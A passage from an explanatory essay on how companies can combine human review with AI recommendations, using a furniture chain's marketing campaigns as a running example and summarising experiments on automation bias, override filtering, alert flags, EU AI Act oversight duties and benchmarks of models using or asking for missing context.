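On the questions that the AI got wrong, people found the ingredient about half the time without help, but hardly ever when shown the AI's wrong suggestion. The designs that made them think recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Those designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over making them wait 30 seconds.

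Across all the questions, the extra thinking did not significantly improve accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people in these designs were right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for those who saw the suggestion at once. That gap could be chance, but if it is real, the extra thinking produces more right answers only when the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. Harmful campaigns are much rarer than that, so a company that wants its director to decide first on every campaign has to justify the effort by the damage a harmful one would do.

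The more people liked and trusted the system they had used, the worse they did when it was wrong. A company that chooses its review software by staff preference may therefore choose badly. The benefit also depended on the person. On questions that the AI got wrong, people who enjoy mental effort improved from 2 to 11 per cent at getting both the old and the new ingredient right. Other people improved from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance.

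In Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer's experiment with the metals retailer's pricing system, salespeople also entered a price before they saw the model's, so the 11 per cent rise in profit came from people who had already chosen a price. No group saw the model's price first, so the experiment can't show how much the order mattered.

It does show how firmly people hold on to a decision once they have made it. Salespeople who saw the model's price left about three quarters of their own prices unchanged. They moved 19 per cent of prices towards the model's, compared with 14 per cent among salespeople who had not seen it. One salesperson was unlikely to follow the model after putting so much thought into a quote. This stubbornness is useful if the director knows about the fire, but wasteful if she only has a feeling that sofas will sell badly. Deciding first also will not remind her of the fire if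 she has forgotten it.

### Asking only for what the model lacks

A company can ask a planner how far to adjust the software's sales forecast for information she has and the software lacks, instead of asking for her own forecast. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, call her answer a private information adjustment. They prove that feeding this adjustment into the algorithm gives more accurate predictions than feeding in her whole forecast, because people make random errors when they work through data the algorithm has already used.

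Suppose the furniture chain's software again forecasts sales of 400 dining chairs, which would be right if the hotel group had not closed. If the chain asks the planner for a whole forecast, she has to estimate ordinary demand as well, and on that she is typically 30 chairs out in one direction or the other. Her estimate of the hotel group's effect is typically 10 chairs out. If the two errors are unrelated, the typical error of her whole forecast is

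√(30² + 10²) ≈ 32 chairs.

If the chain asks only for the effect of the closure and subtracts it from 400, the typical error is 10.

The advantage disappears if she is perfectly consistent about ordinary demand, since both methods have an error of 10. It also shrinks if she is bad at judging the private information. If her estimate of the closure's effect is typically off by 30 chairs, the errors are 42 and 30, and the gap falls from 22 chairs to 12. Ibrahim and colleagues derive the same pattern for the general case, and their experiments with students and online workers supported it.

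In that method, the algorithm makes the final prediction. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports that similar guidance also helped people who made the final prediction themselves, by steering them away from naive advice weighting.

For a campaign, the approval form could include the question "What do you know about this date, these customers or this message that is not in the model's data, and does it make the launch better or worse?" The head of sales could then mention his promise to the department store, which the chain will probably learn about only by asking him. The chain would also have a record of his answer and could later check how often such objections turned out to be right.

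People who feel obliged to answer a compulsory question may put down a rumour, so "nothing" has to be an acceptable answer. A manager who wants to stop a campaign for other reasons may exaggerate. The question also works only for facts that come to mind, so the seven people who approved Tank Day might all have written "nothing".

### Sending people only some of the cases

A director with 50 campaigns to review might do better to read only the ten where she has something to add, but it is hard to pick those ten without knowing what she knows.

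*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) studies the related question of how to aim an algorithm's advice at the cases where people need it. In the experiment, 1,083 online participants each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm had the applicant's personality type. Together, these two facts largely determined whether an applicant was good. A perfectly rational decision-maker with either fact alone would have been right 76 per cent of the time.

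Every applicant for an engineering job was good, so participants needed no help with engineers. Applicants for the other jobs were less certain, with 60 per cent good in sales and 40 per cent in communications. At least half of all applicants with one personality type were good, so an algorithm that simply predicted quality recommended hiring them. But most applicants of that type outside engineering were bad, so a second algorithm, which ignored the engineers, recommended against hiring anyone of that type. Its advice was wrong for the engineers, but McLaughlin and Spiess expected people to override it there.

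| Advice that participants received | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The best prediction for all applicants | 76.2% |
| The best prediction, withheld for some personality types | 78.8% |
| Advice aimed at sales and communications | 81.6% |
| Advice aimed at sales and communications, withheld for some personality types | 80.1% |

A company that followed the aimed advice automatically would have made more mistakes than one that followed the best prediction, but people made better decisions with the aimed advice. Withholding some of it brought no further gain, and the difference between the last two rows could be chance. The experiment therefore supports designing advice around what people already know, with weaker support for withholding advice.

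No marketing director has a chart like the one the participants had, which showed how job and personality type related to quality. Even with the chart, 376 of the 961 participants who received advice answered a question about their algorithm incorrectly, and the benefits were clearer among those who understood how it worked. McLaughlin and Spiess propose applying the idea by training an algorithm on the cases that people get wrong without help, but a furniture chain with two harmful launches on record has almost no such cases.

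Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer trained a second model to predict, from the recorded details of each quote, whether the salesperson or the pricing model would earn more. It assigned 68 per cent of quotes to the pricing model and 32 per cent to salespeople. In their simulation, this earned 3.1 per cent more than leaving every quote to the pricing model. The salespeople received quotes with many items or with unusually high or low weights and costs. Columbia Business School's summary of the research, *Robots vs. Humans* (2024), also lists orders from new customers among the quotes they received. Dividing the quotes this way was worth $9.17 a quote for the salespeople whom the chief executive had rated as more expert, and $3.42 for the others.

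A system like this would probably not send Monday's campaign to the director, because it picks out cases that look unusual in the records, and a sofa discount in the same week as last year looks ordinary. The data doesn't include the fire or the promise, which are what make the campaign unusual.

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer also simulated a rule that can respond to unrecorded facts. It uses the salesperson's price when that is far from the model's, on the assumption that she has information the model lacks, and uses the model's price otherwise. This earned 1.7 per cent more than the model alone. But the rule saves the salesperson no work, because she has to price every quote before anyone can measure the gap.

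The online fashion retailer Zalando tested a filter on human overrides. Its category managers can lower the prices that an algorithm sets. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ranked these changes by how the expected profit margin compared with the margin at the algorithm's price. In a 15-day experiment in 12 countries, they blocked a random selection of the worst-ranked half. Profit on the affected products rose by 237 per cent. The percentage is so large partly because those products were earning so little.

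A second experiment, run over 13 days in eight countries, blocked all of the managers' overrides for a random selection of products. This had no significant effect on profit overall, but blocking the overrides in the better half of the ranking reduced profit. The managers' knowledge was therefore useful, and a simple formula could separate many of the good overrides from the bad ones.

The same formula would be dangerous for decisions about reputation. If the director cancels Monday's sale, she gives up a week's profit to avoid a harm that is not in the sales data, so ranking overrides by expected margin would put hers near the bottom. A company that filters overrides this way should exempt decisions to stop or postpone a campaign.

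### Flagging a case without recommending an action

Software can also alert a person to an important decision and leave the choice to her. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment by Poulidis, Ge, Bastani and Bastani with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI showed the player the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only alerted the player that the moment was critical. In the rest, the players had no help.

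Both kinds of help were better than none. Players who saw the best move chose better at the critical moment, but they then took longer over the following moves and made more mistakes. One admitted to having become lazy. Players who received only a flag gained less at the critical moment, but they thought harder and also played better afterwards. Expert players got more than 70 per cent of the benefit of a recommended move from the flag alone. Weaker players got less, because they could not always find the right move even when they knew there was one.

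A chess player can see the whole position, and a modern chess program is almost never wrong about which moments matter. The experiment therefore tests attention and skill, and provides little evidence about private information. In marketing, most flags for important moments would be false alarms, and staff may learn to ignore them.

Still, a flag suits a director who only needs reminding of the fire. "Anniversary of a fatal fire in a town where we have a shop" is enough for her to recognise the problem. Given a recommendation to cancel, she might just accept or dispute it and never ask whether the chain could move the sale to another week. A new employee, like the weaker chess players, would need more than a warning that the date is sensitive.

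Flags also create a risk on days without one. If staff come to treat the absence of a flag as approval, they may look less carefully at a campaign that breaks a promise to a client, since no list of dates would include such a promise.

### A last check with the power to stop

When a review ends at sign-off, nobody checks for events between then and the launch. Suppose that events that should stop a campaign happen twice a year on average. If the reviewer signs off ten days before the launch, there is about a 5 per cent chance that such an event happens in those ten days. If somebody checks again the day before, the chance of one happening after the last check is about 0.5 per cent.

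To close the gap, the chain could assign one person to review the finished campaign shortly before it goes out. This person would check the final text, the launch date and the towns it will reach against a list of anniversaries, recent disasters and current recalls. They would also need the power to postpone a launch without asking the sales department.

Staff should look up anniversaries much earlier, when moving the campaign costs little, and Starbucks Korea's new checklist starts at the planning stage. Checking dates takes little time. If the chain lists 40 sensitive dates a year and launches 50 campaigns on random days, five or six will fall on a listed date. Holding a half-hour meeting for each would take about three hours a year, plus the time to keep the list up to date.

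Evidence from medicine suggests that reminders work best at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which checklists and deliberate pauses improved doctors' diagnoses more than teaching them about bias did. Starbucks Korea's checklist is therefore likely to prevent more errors than its afternoon history lesson.

Surgical checklists have had mixed results. When eight hospitals around the world adopted the World Health Organization's checklist, deaths among surgical patients fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. When hospitals across the Canadian province of Ontario adopted such checklists, deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could be chance. Both studies compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. The result may have been weaker in Ontario because some staff ticked the boxes without making the checks.

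Marketing staff could answer a question like "Is this date sensitive?" without checking, so the checker should have to leave a record, for example by searching for the date together with the name of each town and writing down the results.

The chain could plant errors to test whether its checker is attentive, as researchers do in experiments on deference. Airports already test their security staff this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The chain could occasionally add an invented campaign with a bad date to the queue, locked so that it can't go out.

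A chain with one harmful campaign every four years would need 80 years to test its checker on 20 real errors, but it could plant 20 errors in two years. If she caught 12 of them, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. That range is wide, but it is enough to distinguish her from someone who approves everything. She might do worse in ordinary work, because frequent tests keep people alert and planted errors may be more obvious than real ones.

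The number of items reviewed at once also matters. At Zalando, pricing managers approve the category managers' changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, and they check only whether the overall discount level is acceptable. This may be a sensible way to control a budget, but it would not catch a single offensive product name.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether people are creditworthy. Makers of these systems must design them so that a person can oversee them effectively while they are in use. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

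The article mostly leaves the form of review open. For example, it does not require reviewers to decide before seeing the AI's answer. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

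Article 14 generally doesn't cover ordinary marketing, so it wouldn't require the furniture chain to have a person review sofa sales before its model launches them. But if the chain used AI to target job advertisements, that system would count as high-risk.

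## Can the missing context be given to the model?

All the forms of review discussed so far depend on a person to supply the facts the model lacks. A company could instead try to make those facts available to the model. How well that works depends on where the facts are.

| Context | Examples at the furniture chain | How a model could get it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | The anniversary of the fire, a rival's recall, yesterday's coach crash | A search tool or a calendar | Nobody runs the search, or the model misses what the result means |
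| Company records | A promise in an email, a complaint from a large client | Permission to read emails, contracts and sales notes | The model misses the right document or relies on the wrong one |
| Unwritten knowledge | A promise made over lunch, a client's mood | Somebody tells it | Nobody mentions the fact, and the model does not ask |

Public facts are the easiest to supply. A language model with a search tool can look up anniversaries, recalls and the morning's news. The chain need not rely on the model to search, because ordinary software can run the same searches before every launch. KFC's German app had the date of the 1938 pogrom but used it for a chicken promotion. A current language model has enough general knowledge to tell a day of mourning from a food festival. It may still miss a fire that only a local newspaper covered, so the chain needs its own list of sensitive dates.

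The head of sales may not want a marketing tool to read the mailbox that contains the promise to the department store, because it probably also contains salary disputes and contract terms. A model with access to company records could notice the signs that a client's mood sometimes leaves there, such as curt emails or late payments, but it would miss a remark made over lunch unless somebody wrote it down.

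### What models do with context they are given

Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Context is Key*, tested whether models can use a fact given to them in writing. They wrote 71 forecasting tasks by hand, each pairing a series of numbers with a short text that a good forecast depends on. Most of the numbers are real data on subjects such as traffic, electricity use and cash withdrawals. Eleven people checked the tasks, and in 95 per cent of their judgments they said the text would improve the forecast.

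In one task, the numbers show a city's electricity consumption. The accompanying text describes a heatwave that began at six one evening, lasted about three hours and raised consumption to about five times the usual level. Nothing in the earlier numbers indicates the spike, so a model without the text forecasts an ordinary evening. The researchers added the spike to the real data.

The researchers sampled five versions of each task, and each model made 25 forecasts for every version. The basic error measure is the average distance between the forecasts and the true value, minus half the average distance between the forecasts themselves. A model that spreads its forecasts widely because the outcome is uncertain therefore loses less than one that is confidently wrong. The full score is

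α × (½ × error inside the region + ½ × error outside it + 10 × penalty)

where the "region" is the period that the text is about, and the penalty is for forecasts that break a limit stated in the text. The factor α puts large and small series on the same scale. Zero is perfect. In a 24-hour forecast, each of the three hours of the heatwave would count seven times as much as any other hour.

| Model | Score without the text | Score with the text |
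|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.473 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4o | 0.441 | 0.274 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B (very small) | 0.305 | 0.463 |
| Chronos-Large (numbers only) | 0.326 | – |

The text cut the error of the best model, Llama, by about two thirds, but it made the smallest model's forecasts worse. Without the text, Llama and GPT-4o did worse than Chronos-Large, a model built only for forecasting numbers. GPT-4o was among the best on most tasks, but a few very large errors worsened its average, including one on a task whose text used scientific notation.

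Those models are now old. In *TimeBraid* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash scores 0.110 and GPT-5.4 scores 0.145. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026) also lists a score of 0.110 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 combined with Chronos-Large. Forecasting from numbers alone has improved too. According to *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026), the newer Chronos2 scores 0.265 without the text, slightly better than GPT-4o did with it. But the best scores with the text are still less than half of Chronos2's.

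Models have improved most at using news of a future event. On tasks with such news, GPT-5.4 scores 0.049 (lower is better), while Chronos-Large, which can't read it, scored 0.379. On tasks whose text explains cause and effect, their scores are much closer, at 0.414 and 0.460. Gemini-2.5-Flash does better on these tasks, with 0.252, but they are also its weakest area.

The benchmark is therefore good evidence that a current model can use a clear fact about a coming event. The heatwave text gives the size of the effect. The marketing director's facts are harder to use because nobody can tell a model how much a sale on the anniversary of the fire will reduce sofa sales. In every benchmark task, somebody has also already picked out the relevant fact and given it to the model.

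### Finding the fact among company documents

In *Dr-CiK*, Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026) built 279 forecasting tasks in which the model had to find the useful facts among 10,342 synthetic documents, such as reports. About two thirds of the documents were designed to mislead. Some described the right organisation at the wrong time, others a similar organisation or a pattern that the past numbers contradicted. In the furniture chain's files, such documents would describe last year's promise to the same department store, or this year's promise to a different one.

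Research agents searched the collection and summarised what they found, and a separate system used the summary to make a forecast. The table shows the results for one such system, MoiraiAgent. A lower forecast error is better.

| What the forecasting system received | Useful facts found | Misleading documents avoided | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | – | – | 0.357 |
| Summary from Bench2Future | 3.3% | 22.7% | 0.539 |
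| Summary from OpenDR | 4.3% | 23.9% | 0.421 |
| Summary from Codex | 27.9% | 42.3% | 0.322 |
| The original text, with no search needed | – | – | 0.228 |

Of the five agents tested, only OpenAI's Codex did research that improved the forecasts. The other four found less than 5 per cent of the useful facts and brought back so much misleading material that this system would have done better without them. On a harder set of 80 tasks written by experts, Codex found 26 per cent of the facts about the past but only 16 per cent of those about planned future events, a category that includes scheduled maintenance and would also include a promise not to discount before the end of the month.

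Newer agents may well find more, but Tang and colleagues expect real collections to be harder than theirs because real sources also contradict one another.

The difficulty came largely from how the researchers hid the facts. They split each useful text into pieces and spread them over several documents, so an agent had to follow a chain from one document to the next. When they instead pooled the original texts of *Context is Key*, which keep each task's facts together, agents found nearly all of them. Even with all the relevant documents and no misleading ones, a forecasting model in one test did worse than with no text at all, but it did well when it received the same facts as a short list.

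This gives the furniture chain a reason to record promises in one place. Suppose the head of sales mentions 80 per cent of his promises in his emails. If an agent finds 28 per cent of those, as Codex did with the synthetic facts, the model receives about 22 per cent of all his promises. If he entered the same 80 per cent in a register with the product, the client and the end date, ordinary software could check every campaign against it and find nearly all of those promises. Keeping the register would take him a few minutes a week, and his mailbox would stay private.

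### Would the same AI have caught "Tank Day"?

A model might also catch an error by reading the finished advertisement. In *What a coffee tumbler tells us about responsibility in the AI era*, Engelland (2026) wrote that the AI blamed for Starbucks Korea's slogan "would have caught it in a heartbeat" if anyone had asked it to check the campaign. He assumes that AI wrote the slogan, but eNCA's *Starbucks Korea reveals series of mishaps leading to 'Tank Day' campaign* reports only that staff used AI to develop the campaign.

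Breen takes the opposite view. He argues that AI lacks historical instinct and that a machine cannot understand collective memory, though he allows that future versions may catch such mistakes by recognising patterns. But many texts mention a tank, 18 May and Gwangju together, so a model does not need to feel grief to connect them. Sharing the memory also does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch the mistake, since seven people who shared it approved the campaign.

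Engelland's claim is plausible, but he does not report a test, and nobody else seems to have published one. Such a test would be easy to design badly, because a model with a search tool would now find the scandal itself. Asking whether anything in the advertisement is "historically radioactive", as Engelland suggests, also gives the model a strong hint, though a company could ask the same question about every campaign. A system that objected to every advertisement would also catch Tank Day. A fair test would use a model trained before May 2026, without search, and mix the Tank Day campaign with several hundred harmless Korean advertisements, each shown with its launch date. It would count both the harmful campaigns the model missed and the harmless ones it flagged.

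The closest test that reports both figures is about hand gestures. *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) covers 288 gesture-country pairs, such as crossed fingers in Vietnam, where the sign can be obscene. People from each region rated how offensive the gesture was there. When the researchers named a gesture and a country and asked GPT-4o for a rating, it recognised 87 per cent of the offensive pairs but only 42 per cent of the harmless ones.

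Suppose a model screened 1,000 campaigns at those rates, and five of them were harmful. It would catch about four of the five and flag about 577 harmless ones, or roughly 130 false alarms for each catch. These figures are probably too pessimistic for an ordinary advertisement, because GPT-4o is an old model and every gesture in the test is offensive somewhere, which makes the harmless pairs unusually hard to clear.

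The same study supports Engelland on another point. When a question mentioned only a gesture's meaning, such as wishing someone luck in Vietnam, GPT-4o was wrong in 82.8 per cent of cases, typically because it suggested the American gesture. So a model can suggest something offensive that it would recognise as offensive if asked directly. A separate check of an advertisement is therefore a sensible precaution, even if the model that wrote it does the checking.

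Other studies suggest that hidden or local meanings are harder to detect than open abuse:

- *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) trained two small models to pick out unsafe content. Their F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, was about 14 to 16 per cent lower for content that only some cultures object to than for content that everyone considered unsafe.
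- *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on Chinese reviews in which writers disguise their meaning with coded language. The model that found the most coded reviews also raised more false alarms.
- Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. The systems had to separate harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar, and they fell short of native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

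Most of the systems in these studies are smaller than the best current models, so the results are limited evidence of how well those models would do. The results do suggest that a company should test its checker in its customers' language. Sabadin and colleagues also give an example that a checker could not judge from the text alone. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is sinister from an adult stranger but innocent from an older brother planning a surprise, so the checker has to know who sent it. Similarly, nothing in the text of the sofa advertisement would show that it breaks a promise.

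Models can also check advertisements against written rules. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (2026) describes a system that does this and was tested on synthetic advertisements. But somebody has to supply the rules, and if Starbucks Korea had already had a rule against referring to tanks on 18 May, it would probably not have needed the system to catch the problem.

A company could use a model to flag campaigns without waiting for a proper test. At 50 campaigns a year, even a model that flagged just over half of them would produce fewer than 30 warnings. A person could read each in a few minutes if it included a reason, such as the name of a specific event.

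### Asking for a fact that nobody supplied

If the promise is not in any record, the model can get it only from a person. The head of sales may not realise that it matters, so the model has to detect that information is missing and prompt him for it.

Language models are better at noticing that context is missing than at obtaining it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. In an experiment in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced an agent's task with "xxxx". Agents could still keep choosing actions, and some did so after acknowledging that the task was missing.

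*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difficulty with puzzles that a model can solve only after asking for *k* missing facts. If the furniture chain's model must find out whether a promise covers these sofas and when that promise ends, *k* is 2. The researchers tested models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash on problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge.

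In the logic problems, the models almost never mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated how many were missing more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model named exactly the right facts in more than 40 per cent of problems with two missing facts, or 20 per cent of those with three. Telling the models how many facts they needed helped only a little. They solved the problems when they received the missing facts, so weak reasoning did not cause their failures.

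The models also tended to stop asking questions too soon. A poor first question did little harm if the next one was useful. When several facts were missing, the models that kept asking questions longer did better. In the medical problems, asking in the wrong order reduced accuracy even when a model eventually had every fact it needed.

These puzzles are easier than the director's case in one way, because in most of them the model chooses its questions from a fixed list, whereas nobody has a list of everything that could be wrong with a sofa campaign.

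Agents can ask for too much clarification as well as too little. *LHAW* (2026) studied agents on long tasks with incomplete instructions. Among the trials in which an agent asked something, GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38 per cent, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31 per cent. Across all models, too little clarification was more common in failed trials (48 per cent) than in trials overall (26 per cent). The missing answers may have caused the failures, or hard tasks may make both too little clarification and failure more likely.

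Better instructions may not be enough to fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask when necessary either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to help. They propose a training method with two rewards, one based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer and the other on whether the request was ambiguous. The method needs examples with known correct answers, and a furniture chain has few of them.

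Developers are also under little pressure to train models to ask, because guessing usually works. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier medical benchmark on which a mid-sized model got 60 to 70 per cent of cases right without asking for any of the missing information. A marketing model that never asked about promises would also be right about most campaigns.

A company can avoid part of the problem by deciding what to ask in advance. In the 400-launch example, knowing about the recalls was worth 1,500 per launch on average. If a standard question to the head of sales had only a one-in-ten chance of revealing such a fact when there was one, it would still be worth 150 per launch, more than the cost of two minutes of his time. But twenty such questions per campaign would add up to 1,000 a year, and he would soon answer them without thinking.

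A model can also state its assumptions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague requests into three groups: asking a question, stating an assumption and going ahead, or showing no sign of noticing the vagueness. "This plan assumes that no agreement with a retailer limits discounts in May" takes the director a second to read, and it may remind her of the promise without delaying the work.

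### How much of the gap can better access close?

People who expect better access to close most of the gap can point to how quickly results have improved. In 2024 the best model's error on *Context is Key* was 0.159, and by 2026 an inexpensive model had reached 0.110. Search tools can find recalls and anniversaries. Much of what people call intuition about a client is information that a company could record, and models can read far more of it than any manager. On this view, the promise to the department store is missing because of poor record-keeping, and keeping a register would fix that.

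The other view is that only people will know some facts, however good the tools become. The head of sales may have made his promise ten minutes ago, or he may not want to write it down because, for instance, a leak would annoy another retailer. An executive who knows of a planned merger may be legally obliged to keep it from most colleagues, and so from any system those colleagues can question. If the company began recording every conversation, people would probably save their frankest remarks for places without a microphone.

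The two views disagree about what share of the decisive facts somebody writes down in time, in a form that a model can find. Nobody seems to have measured this share for marketing. The optimists have the stronger case for public facts, since the information is already available and a routine search takes little effort. They are also right that a model can be given the context in company records, but *Dr-CiK* suggests that giving an agent access to the files is not yet enough. For a private promise, the model still depends on the person who made it to disclose it.

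Human reviewers may also need to be given the missing context. If four of the chain's 20 managers know about the promise, a manager chosen at random to review the decision has a 20 per cent chance of knowing about it. If the sales staff enter 60 per cent of their promises in a register, a model that checks the register is three times as likely to find the promise as that reviewer is to know about it. A new marketing director from another city would not know about the fire either, and would need the list of dates as much as the model does.
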